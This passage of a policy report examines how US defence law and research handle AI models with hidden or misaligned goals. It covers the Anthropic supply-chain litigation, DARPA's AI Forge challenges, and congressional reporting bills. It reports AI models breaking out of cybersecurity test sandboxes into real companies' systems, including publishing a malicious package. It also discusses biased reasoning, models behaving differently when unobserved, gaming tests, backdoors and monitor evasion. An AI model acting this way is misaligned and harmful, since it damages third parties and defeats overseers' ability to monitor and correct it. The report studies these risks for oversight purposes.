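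The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation a month later in a 2–1 vote. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as accepting that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but holding that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court was not persuaded by the remote-access argument, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) adds that the court noted several occasions when trained-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" in this law means deliberate, deceptive subversion and cannot cover a contractor's "honest and upfront" limits.

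On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, objecting in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary power over every contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now the second designation stands. The Pentagon was due to finish removing Claude by 30 September, although at the July hearing Lin mentioned reports that the Pentagon was expanding its use of Claude.

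Neither statute is a good fit for a goal that arises by accident. Section 3252 requires an adversary. The majority reads § 4713 much more broadly, to cover well-meant training, but that reading still requires a person who manipulates the product. If a model learned to chase friendly radars without its developer's knowledge, the government would have to argue that ordinary training counts as manipulation even when nobody wanted the result. A court might accept that argument because the majority gave motive little weight, but this case did not raise the question.

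### Obedience and hidden goals

The dispute mixes up three properties of a model. An obedient model carries out its operator's lawful instructions. A model that agrees with its developer's values follows the principles the developer tried to teach it. A model without hidden goals pursues no unintended aims that its developer and operator don't know about.

Suppose a headquarters wants a language model to rank suspected air-defence sites, and to send the ranking either to a human planner or straight to armed drones. Three invented versions show how the properties come apart:

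| Version | Obeys lawful orders | Passes its developer's tests | Free of hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trained it to refuse to send targets straight to drones | No | Yes | Yes |
| The buyer retrained that model to remove the refusal | Yes | No | Yes |
| A rival's model has no such limit but learned to rank highest whatever the planner already suspects | Yes | Yes | No |

The rival's model went wrong because planners graded its rankings during training and gave higher marks to the ones they agreed with. It passes the developer's tests because similar people grade those tests too. It never refuses an order, and every statement it makes about a site may be true, so it could also pass a test of objectivity. A buyer who screened for refusals and ideology would choose it over the first model. An audit would have a better chance of finding the fault, for example by giving the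 model the same evidence twice with a different hint each time about what the planner thinks.

From the Pentagon's side, a trained-in refusal is an aim the operator did not intend, so an official could reasonably call it misaligned. It was not hidden, though, because Anthropic had put the two forbidden uses in its terms. Obedience also matters for safety. A model that won't stop when its operator tells it to is dangerous whatever its goals are, and people who worry about misalignment want models to accept correction. But testing whether a model will stop is different from testing whether it will perform every lawful mission. An "any lawful use" clause concerns permission to use the model, which a contract can grant without changing anything the model has learned.

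At the July hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, argued that a company intent on sabotage would not take a public stand on safety. It would promise anything and then carry out the sabotage. The same reasoning applies to a model that has a hidden goal and can tell when someone is testing it. Such a model has a strong reason to comply, as the sleeper agents did until their trigger appeared. Open refusal is therefore poor evidence of a hidden goal, and a model that never refuses may still have one.

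### Whether the Pentagon was looking for motives

The Pentagon largely defines unwanted motives in AI models as ideology or refusal, but this does not show that it searches for them. Hegseth's memorandum bans ideological tuning and limits on lawful use, Michael complained of policy preferences, and Harlow warned of a "corporate moral judgment" built into a future model. All three objected to flaws that a supplier introduces on purpose.

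There is much less evidence that the Pentagon searched for misaligned goals. When Lin asked in July for specific facts that justified distrust, Harlow mostly cited the company's conduct: its refusal of the contract term, the executive's question about a military operation, its statements to the press and a hostile internal message. The audit he or his colleagues had mentioned in March concerned Anthropic's access to Claude, a computer security matter. The evidence about the model itself consisted of refusals that users had run into by chance. And if Lin is right that the measures were really meant to punish a critic, the talk of values was partly a justification for doing so and is weaker evidence of what the Pentagon wants from its models.

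The remedy also suggests that officials were more worried about Anthropic than about what training can do to any model. Mongan pointed out that every frontier model is opaque and every developer has privileged access to its own. Replacing Claude with models from OpenAI or Google removes Anthropic's values, but it does not address goals that the replacements may have learned by accident. The most direct mention of that problem in the case came from Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, who told the court that language models can act against the goals of the people who trained them, and that the danger grows when they act with little supervision. Anthropic used this point to defend its limits on use, so the court never had to consider whether the Pentagon should test models for such goals.

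Even so, the government's argument could lead to testing that finds misaligned goals. If every update might contain an undisclosed guardrail, the natural response is to run each new version on a large set of lawful military tasks, compare it with the previous version, and investigate wherever it refuses or does unexpectedly badly. Testers would be looking for restrictions the supplier had hidden, but a drop in performance could also reveal a shortcut or a goal that nobody chose. They would still miss a fault that both versions shared, and a model that deliberately underperformed might make its results look natural. The department has asked for a system that could run such comparisons, and DARPA's AI Forge programme explicitly mentions misaligned goals, so concerns within the Pentagon go beyond Hegseth's and Michael's.

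## AI Forge, a defence programme that names misaligned goals

On 1 June 2026, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal funder of university research, launched AI Forge, a programme of university projects on AI for national security. The two agencies work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing centre at NIST. Unlike SABER, which covers only failures that an attacker causes, AI Forge also covers models that learned the wrong goal in ordinary training. It is the strongest evidence that American defence research has widened beyond attacks to include misaligned goals.

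### From the AI Action Plan to 15 challenges

AI Forge began as one sentence in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. As DARPA quotes it, the sentence called for a programme, led by DARPA with CAISI and NSF, to advance "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". Interpretability research is meant to make a model's behaviour understandable to people. DARPA uses "control" to mean techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent. The plan puts these subjects under their own heading, separate from the headings on AI evaluations and on adoption by the Department of Defense.

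According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the plan's reason for the programme was that unpredictable AI systems are hard to use where the stakes for national security are high. A model can be unpredictable even when no enemy is attacking it, so the case for studying control did not depend on the case for robustness.

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the proposal. Joe O'Brien hoped it would also cover neglected subjects, such as how AI agents interact with each other. O'Brien and a colleague, Oliver Guest, complained more broadly that the whole plan's focus on beating foreign rivals played down the danger to both sides from powerful AI systems operating outside human control.

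In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a slide presentation by the programme's manager, describes the outcome as a consensus on what to research. In a memorandum the same month, Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. The two positions are compatible because a department can field imperfect models now and fund research that might improve later ones.

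DARPA published the resulting list, *Critical AI Challenges for National Security*, on the day of the launch. It has 15 challenges, five each for interpretability, control and robustness. The table shows where DARPA put some of the problems and what it assumed about their causes.

| Problem | Part of the list | Assumed cause |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards the wrong thing, or the model generalizes badly | Control | Training |
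| An agent's goals diverge from its operator's intent | Control | Training |
| Flawed synthetic data or an unchecked update changes a model | Control | Accident in the supply chain |
| Operators can't tell how an agent formed its goals | Interpretability | Not specified |
| Poisoned training data creates a backdoor | Robustness | An enemy |
| Some agents in a group deceive the others | Robustness | An enemy |
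| New data gradually corrupts a model that is still learning | Robustness | An enemy |

### Learned goals in the control research

DARPA introduces its first control challenge by describing many AI failures as "failures of intent". It names goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization as the causes, but it loosely defines goal misgeneralization as a learned capability that works in training and "fails catastrophically" in a new situation. Shah, Varma and colleagues instead use the term for a system that remains capable in the new situation but pursues a different goal.

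The difference would matter to anyone building a test from DARPA's wording. The hypothetical drone that learned to fly to radar signals approaches a friendly radar as skilfully as it approached its targets in training. It would pass a test that checked only whether its flying and navigation held up in new terrain. DARPA probably intends the usual meaning, because it treats the problem as one of intent, but a research team would do well to use the stricter definition.

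DARPA proposes building models that recognize the limits of their competence and ask for guidance when the stakes are high. This could help if the drone treated a friendly radar as something new. But a radar signal led to a reward in every training mission, so the drone may well treat the friendly radar as an especially clear target. Uncertainty is a useful warning only if the model is also uncertain about its goal. DARPA also wants each method to come with tests that provide evidence that the model does what its operator intends. Such a test could reveal the drone's misaligned goal even if the drone never asked for help.

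The clearest statement about misaligned goals is in a challenge on sandboxing, which means confining an agent to a restricted environment. DARPA tells researchers to assume that the agent may be untrustworthy, and one fundamental reason it gives is "internal misalignment, where the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent". Shah, Irpan and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar stance when they compared a misaligned model to an untrusted insider. DARPA is applying a computer security practice to its own side's model, without assuming that an enemy has tampered with it.

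Still, a team can confine an agent without learning its goals. If the sandbox worked, the radar-seeking drone would do less damage, but its owners might never learn why it kept pushing against the same limit. The sandboxing challenge is good evidence that DARPA worries about learned goals, but weaker evidence that it wants to detect them.

The evaluation challenge comes closest to a search for hidden goals. DARPA observes that capable agents can learn that they are being tested and "game" the test, and asks for red-teaming that looks for "deception and goal drift". Goal drift is a gradual change in what an agent pursues. GARD dealt with enemies who deceive an AI, whereas this challenge deals with an AI that may deceive its testers.

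DARPA also wants testers to intervene in a scenario instead of just watching, and to estimate the risk of rare disasters as well as average performance. The drone shows why. Suppose a friendly radar is on nearby in one mission out of 1,000, and the drone always flies to it. If testers fly n ordinary missions, the chance that they never see the fault is

$$P(\text{fault unseen}) = (1-0.001)^n$$

After 100 missions, the chance is still about 90%, and the testers would need about 3,000 missions to bring it down to 5%. If they placed a friendly radar in the scene themselves, one mission would be enough. They would first have to think of changing the radar, which is more likely in a programme that pays people to disrupt scenarios in many ways. Extra missions would help less against an agent that recognizes tests, because it could behave well in all of them.

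DARPA's provenance challenge covers the history of a model and its components, including mishaps such as flawed AI-generated data corrupting later training. DARPA asks for "diff testing", which compares how successive versions behave. The government's argument in the Anthropic case suggested the same kind of test, but DARPA's version does not require testers to suspect the supplier.

### An enemy in every robustness challenge

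All five robustness challenges assume an attack by what DARPA calls "a thinking adversary". This adversary may be an enemy AI system that probes for weaknesses thousands of times a second. In these challenges, a force's own model is only a target or something the enemy has subverted.

This part of the programme also covers backdoors. DARPA accepts that nobody can realistically guarantee the integrity of training data taken from the whole internet, and that a small, constant number of malicious files may be enough to create a backdoor. It therefore asks for ways to limit the damage, including sensitive tests of a model's behaviour that work even if nobody can find the poisoned files.

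A behavioural test could also catch a goal that a model learned without being poisoned. But DARPA tells researchers on this challenge to specify their threat model, including the stage of training at which the poison enters, and a team studying clean data would have no attacker to describe.

The division is awkward for work like *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors to study goals that a model might hide on its own. A follow-up would belong with the research on poisoned data because of its method, but with control because of its purpose.

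The challenge on continual learning has a similar problem. Some models keep learning from new data while in use, and an enemy can gradually feed them poisoned data. DARPA holds that the benefits of this learning outweigh the risks, and wants methods for telling harmless changes in the data from hostile ones. If the drone kept learning at the front, every enemy vehicle it found for three months might have its radar on, simply because the enemy happened to operate that way. Nobody would have tampered with the data, so a filter for hostile data would correctly let it through, and the drone's tendency to seek out radar would get stronger.

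Here "harmless" can only mean that no enemy was involved, so the filter, like TrojAI's Ex-Ray, would exclude some of what a researcher looking for learned goals would want to examine.

O'Brien's suggestion about interacting agents is also on this side of the list. In that challenge, DARPA asks how a group of agents can keep cooperating after an enemy has subverted some of them, but not what happens when no agent has been subverted and their learned goals conflict. For example, two allied drones might both be drawn to the same radar and leave the rest of the area uncovered, without any attacker being involved.

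There are practical reasons to study attacks and learned goals separately. Researchers who study attacks need to specify what an enemy can reach, while those who study learned goals need to vary the training and observe what the model learns. The remedies also differ, since a military that finds poisoned data may have to secure its supply chain, while one that finds an accidental goal may have to change the model's reward. But investigators often can't tell which problem they have until late in their work.

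Interpretability research may be the best way to serve both adversarial robustness and the detection of misaligned goals. DARPA asks how agents form goals, make plans, use tools and update their memories, and wants tools that generate testable explanations when an agent departs from its intended behaviour. Such a tool might trace the behaviour to a particular training process. For the drone, it might identify missions in which every vehicle emitted a signal, and for the classifier in IARPA's example of a Trojan, photographs of soldiers labelled as civilians. An analyst could use the tool without first deciding whether the cause was accident or sabotage.

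Another interpretability challenge deals with failures that build up over many steps, when investigators cannot access the model's internals. A military force that uses a commercial model through its developer's servers may lack that access. However, DARPA's challenge starts after a failure has happened, and an audit is most useful beforehand.

DARPA also warns that automated explanations can be fluent but unfaithful to what the model is doing. The warning is sensible given the false confessions in AuditBench. A false explanation could lead an operator to trust a model with a hidden goal.

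### Money and applicants

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, outlines projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year, with several awards expected annually. *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, gives a cap of $1.5 million per project in the first cycle, including labour and overhead. Applicants estimate their computing needs separately, and AI companies are to contribute computing power and credits for using their models.

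DARPA has not published a total, but as a rough estimate, eight awards a year at the $1.5 million cap would cost $12 million. That is about the combined value of the three known SABER contracts, which cover two years of work. An even three-way split would leave $4 million for control, and some of that would go to subjects such as sandboxing, which do not require identifying a goal. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, more than 130 times the cap on one project. Both figures are ceilings, and one agreement is only a small part of what the Pentagon spends on adopting AI, so the comparison is only a rough guide to scale.

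Only American universities and military academies may apply, and their lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign nationals can work on a project with approval. Each university can submit one five-page abstract per cycle, on one challenge. Because the programme treats goals and attacks as separate challenges, this rule separates them in the projects too. A university could propose to test whether a backdoor detector also finds accidental goals, but it would have to submit the idea under one challenge.

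Riverside Research administers the competition and passes the abstracts to a governing council led by DARPA and NSF. The council invites some teams to a pitch day, makes the final selection, and sees a demonstration at the end of each project. According to GovSignals, the government sponsors include the Army, Navy and Air Force, US Cyber Command, IARPA, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. That office is also responsible for the 30-day fielding target, so it has an interest both in delivering models quickly and in research on what may be wrong with them.

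For anyone interested in hidden goals, AI Forge has the advantage of being more open than SABER. Much of SABER is classified, while AI Forge funds open research and encourages teams to release their work under permissive open-source licences. Other governments, AI companies and outside researchers could then use a test developed for a military agent and check whether it works.

### Progress since June

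Universities sent DARPA nearly 130 responses to its request, and DARPA took this as proof of nationwide demand. The responses are better evidence of universities' demand for research money and computing power than of what commanders want from AI, although the list of sponsors gives some evidence of that.

The first application round has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. No awards appear to be public. An undated counter on the programme's site shows 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

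DARPA promised to update the challenges every six months, and a second list was out by October. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows nine challenges in place of 15, and adds a fourth area, assurance, to the original three. (The page also gives CAISI what seems to be a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

The new control headings cover keeping agents within authorized bounds, checking that they remain steerable when objectives and conditions change, and controlling AI systems that do research on their own. The "objectives" are apparently the mission's. Checking whether an agent follows a new order is different from checking whether it learned an unintended goal, though a persistent learned goal could be one reason it doesn't follow the order.

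None of the second list's headings mentions learned goals, but this is weak evidence that DARPA has lost interest in them, because the first list's control headings did not mention them either. DARPA instead put goal misgeneralization and deception in the explanations under headings such as "Verifiable Steerability of AI Models" and "Predictive Evaluation for Mission Assurance". Poisoned training data had a heading in the first list but has none in the second.

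The addition of assurance may prove more important. One of its challenges is how to justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change. A decision to field a system needs evidence that justifies this trust, and a convincing case for trusting an agent ought to include some evidence about its goals.

### From a research agenda to a required test

The first list shows that officials and companies recognize misaligned goals as a national security problem, but it is less clear how much of that recognition comes from the armed forces. Eight AI companies helped reach the consensus, and terms such as "goal misgeneralization" come from research that AI companies and universities had been publishing for years. The chief AI officers agreed to the list, but they may have cared more about other items. When Marge summarized the control problem in August, he described safety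 filters that fail under stress and did not mention learned goals.

DARPA's general argument for the programme is that industry neglects these problems because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. This is convincing for military conditions and certification standards, but less so for hidden goals, since Anthropic itself ran some of the best-known experiments on them. Public money can still fund different work on hidden goals, such as tests on military tasks by researchers who don't work for the developer.

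The post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, calls the programme "a crucial step" towards getting alignment research into government and military use. It may be, but demonstrating a result to a governing council does not oblige anyone to use it. DARPA hypothesises that the research will speed up the adoption of AI. A tool that finds a misaligned goal would serve that purpose if the developer could quickly fix the model. Otherwise, it would give officials a reason to delay, and the Pentagon's January policy treats delay as the greater danger.

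The infrastructure for turning research into routine tests was missing when the Action Plan came out. Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS wrote at the time that the Pentagon had no testbeds or testing guidance specifically for frontier AI. He wanted outside experts to supplement the suppliers' own evaluations. His colleague Jenny Marron noted that the first three executive orders after the plan dealt only with promoting and accelerating AI, and wondered whether the plan's security measures would get their own orders.

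GARD is a precedent for moving research into military use, since some of its tools reached the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office within about five years. AI Forge could be faster, because its projects last only a year. But a project that started in January 2027 could run until January 2028, and a force that met its 30-day target could field several new models in that time. Even if the project produced a good test for hidden goals, somebody would have to make it a condition of fielding, and the Barrier Removal Board could waive that condition unless a statute required it.

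## The 2026 break-ins by AI models and the duty to report bad behaviour

Congress could require by law that AI models be tested for hidden goals. It had reason to consider this in the summer of 2026, when several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The companies did not blame an enemy for the models' behaviour. Two Senate bills, one of which predates the disclosures, would require AI suppliers to report such behaviour to the Pentagon. But a duty to report what they find would not by itself require suppliers to search for it.

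### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

OpenAI was the first to disclose a break-in, on 21 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), several OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On 23 July, Anthropic began checking 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three break-ins, and it published an account of them on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January.

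All four happened in an exercise called capture the flag, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information from another machine. Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environments, built by an outside company called Irregular, had a live connection by mistake. The instructions set no limit on where Claude could look. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

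In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, 15 real systems installed it, and the model then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it realized they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. In July, Anthropic could reach only two of the three organizations it then knew about, and neither had noticed anything.

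Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). Meta and Google confirmed the break-ins.

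The faulty internet connection does not explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorized actions.

### Why Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned

In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they were offline and they could reasonably have taken real systems for simulated ones. In September, it withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It instead attributed the behaviour to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing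 a task even when this could cause harm.

The best evidence came from rerunning Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, after editing what it had seen. If the model had attacked because it falsely believed the internet was not real, stronger signs that it was real should have made the attack less likely. These signs made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so the belief probably played some part.

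Anthropic also showed the same outputs to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the history of the run, and they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. In follow-up questions, the model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Its internal activations suggested that its answers might not match its internal state, though Anthropic calls this evidence weak.

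The researchers then built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% rate may be a poor predictor of their behaviour on the real internet.

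It is less clear whether this counts as a misaligned *goal*. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models pursued an aim beyond the assigned task, tried to hide its actions or worked with other models. The models did try to capture the flag, but Anthropic wanted them to do so inside the exercise, and Mythos 5 acted as though its task were to capture the flag by any available means. Under the behavioural definition that Shah, Varma and colleagues use, that could count as competently pursuing a different task. It is at least misaligned behaviour that nobody deliberately introduced. Anthropic looked for its origin in training and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training did not directly reward it.

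Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Some of its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. This fits METR's later doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic found the break-ins during a security investigation prompted by a breach at another company. It searched for signs of internet access, first in the 141,006 test runs and then in about 481 million transcripts of tests and training. The first scan of those transcripts flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The investigation found a fault that no attacker had caused, which is good evidence that guarding against intrusion can uncover misalignment. But the method depends on misbehaviour that reaches the internet.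 It would miss a model that quietly favoured one side in an intelligence briefing, because the transcript would contain no web address.

### Responses in Washington

Members of Congress reacted first. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act, a broad AI bill, to include language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, a bipartisan group in the House was demanding immediate legislation because of the Hugging Face breach (Camden, 2026, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*).

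On 29 September, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The timing alone does not show that the break-ins prompted the order. On 4 October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", to be led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

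Six frontier developers are party to the accord. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Such a body could require alignment audits of its members, but those companies would then decide how demanding the audits of their own models should be.

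*Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a letter in which Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing. They also wanted federal agencies to test models more rigorously for security threats and "sandbox evasion". A model can escape from a sandbox without an enemy's help, so the senators were asking agencies to look for behaviour that nobody had planted. However, the letter has no legal force, and a test for escape attempts would miss a misaligned model that did not try to escape.

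Pressure at the Pentagon to adopt new models quickly had continued through the summer. A presidential memorandum of 5 June gave Hegseth 120 days, until early October, to revise procurement so that the department could quickly start using the most advanced models from several suppliers. In it, Trump also called for AI systems that respect the chain of command, a demand for obedience that did not include a search for hidden goals.

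In November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. The department said only the name was changing and existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Congress has made the office's head responsible for deciding how the Pentagon assesses models.

### The law in force

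Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, and the one for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, before the break-ins and Hegseth's January memorandum. Three of its sections relate most directly to hidden goals.

| Section | What the Pentagon must set up | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1513 | A security framework for AI systems and their suppliers | Progress report to Congress by 16 June 2026 |
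| 1533 | A team and a standard framework for assessing models | Team by 1 June 2026, framework by 1 June 2027, assessment of major systems by 1 January 2028 |
| 1535 | A committee on advanced AI | Committee by 1 April 2026, report by 31 January 2027 |

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a security framework aimed at enemies. The framework must cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft, and the Pentagon must then change its procurement rules so that suppliers follow it. Protection must be proportional to the harm that theft of the technology or tampering with it would cause. By that measure, the risk of a model going wrong on its own would not call for extra protection.

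Section 1513 protects the software used to evaluate whether an AI system is trustworthy, along with the model's weights and training data. A supplier would therefore have to secure its evaluation software against intruders, but the section does not require the software to test for goals, or require anyone to run it.

A neighbouring provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025), requires a department-wide security policy with standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI. The stated purpose is to protect systems from "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", although "testing, auditing and monitoring" could also describe an alignment audit. Section 1507 bars the defense secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams, which test security, without first giving Congress a certification, according to *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National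 Defense Authorization Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025) has more potential because its requirements don't depend on there being an attacker. It directs the Pentagon to create a team from across the department, under its chief AI officer, to write a standard framework for assessing models. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, documentation of how developers built the models, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The team may add anything else it considers appropriate.

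The statute's mention of ethical principles gives some support to Pistillo and Stix's argument that the Pentagon's existing principles call for tests for hidden goals. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a statute, so the framework has to address ethical principles in some form. But Congress did not say which principles, or what would prove compliance, and Hegseth could rewrite the principles. His January memorandum had already changed what the department means by responsible AI.

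In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) criticize the slow timetable. The first assessments are not due until two years after the act became law, while developers release new frontier models many times a year.

They also question which systems count as "major". A system must have at least 500 users in the department each year, and systems used only for research or testing are exempt. A language model that helped 50 planners choose targets could therefore escape the required assessment, although a hidden goal in that model might do more harm than one in an office assistant with 50,000 users.

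*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025) creates the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to prepare the Pentagon for systems more advanced than any that existed when the act was written, including artificial general intelligence. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its tasks include planning how to evaluate such systems, reduce their risks and let humans override them, and studying what enemies might do with similar systems.

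This committee has the broadest reason to think about misaligned goals, because one reason a commander might need to override a system is that its goal conflicts with the commander's intent. But the committee's duties are to make policy, analyse and report. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due, and note that it has no staff or budget of its own. Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the department's plans for the committee.

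Basumallik and colleagues report that there was no public sign of the committee by 30 June. The Pentagon may still have met its deadline, because it does not have to announce the committee's creation. The deadlines for the section 1533 team and the section 1513 progress report have also passed, but the law requires the Pentagon to inform only congressional committees. The committee's January report will be easier to check, because the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

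Sections 1512, 1513, 1533 and 1535 do not require a test of a model's goals. The word "alignment" appears in them once, where Congress asks whether the Pentagon's policies match industry frameworks. The word "goals" also appears once, referring to targets that help the department plan its spending.

### The two Senate bills

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656; U.S. Senate, 2026) on 2 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill would require every supplier of a frontier model to accept a contract clause obliging it to report, among other things, stolen weights, poisoned data, backdoors and "materially concerning model behavior". Its examples of such behaviour include "deceptive behavior" and "unauthorized autonomous action".

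The limit is 72 hours for theft, foreign espionage, supply-chain compromises and poisoning, and seven days for vulnerabilities, backdoors and concerning behaviour. Initial reports would go to the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael, and the Pentagon would have another seven days to notify Congress. Giving backdoors and concerning behaviour the same limit is practical because a company that finds strange behaviour may not know for weeks whether somebody planted it.

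Gillibrand also joined Banks on the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. As Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, the bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to describe their security practices, list who has access to model weights, and disclose past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other "concerning" behaviour. Every 90 days they would have to certify that this information remained accurate and complete. They would have to report security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying conduct by a model within seven days of finding that it was material.

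The $100 million threshold could exclude companies whose models the military uses widely but buys cheaply. The bill might also not cover Anthropic, because the Pentagon left the company out of the agreements it announced with eight technology companies in May.

Banks explained the bill to Vincent by pointing to enemies who steal technology and exploit "any weak link", while Gillibrand warned about deploying powerful AI without guardrails. One could read the bill as an example of concern about spies extending to AI models. If a company has to watch its employees for sabotage, it seems natural to watch a model that can act like an employee too.

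The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a proposed change to the House's fiscal 2027 defence bill, counts against this reading. In it, Representative Jackson of Texas proposed voluntary guidance for AI contractors on insider threats and espionage. The guidance covers staff vetting, access controls, monitoring and anomaly detection, but it does not mention bad behaviour by models. Jackson drafted it in June, before the break-ins came to light, whereas reports of the Banks bill appeared in October. The break-ins may explain some of the difference, and so may Gillibrand, whose earlier bill already listed model behaviours.

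It is unclear whether either Senate bill's text has been included in the fiscal 2027 act. By July, the House and Senate drafts of that act had provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but Basumallik and colleagues describe these as covering reporting within the Pentagon. A duty on the department's own staff would not apply to a supplier's laboratory, where all of Anthropic's incidents began. Banks also joined Senator Adam Schiff on an amendment about collaboration on "adversarial threats and AI security risks". The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, which left it available for senators to take up later.

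### The Mythos 5 incident under Gillibrand's bill

The table applies each part of the definition in Gillibrand's bill to the Mythos 5 break-in, assuming that the bill's reporting clause had been in force in July 2026 and that Anthropic had been a covered supplier.

| Part | What a supplier must report | Limit | Does the break-in count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Theft of model weights, or a model's own attempt to copy them out | 72 hours | No |
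| B | Attempts by a foreign adversary to get at models or secrets | 72 hours | No |
| C | A compromise of the supply chain behind a model | 72 hours | Probably not |
| D | Poisoning or unauthorized alteration of data, monitors or testing systems | 72 hours | Probably not |
| E | A backdoor, vulnerability or failure of access controls | 7 days | Arguable |
| F | Materially concerning behaviour not already disclosed to the Pentagon | 7 days | Very likely |
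| G | Any other incident that the defense secretary considers urgent | None stated | Only if the secretary says so |

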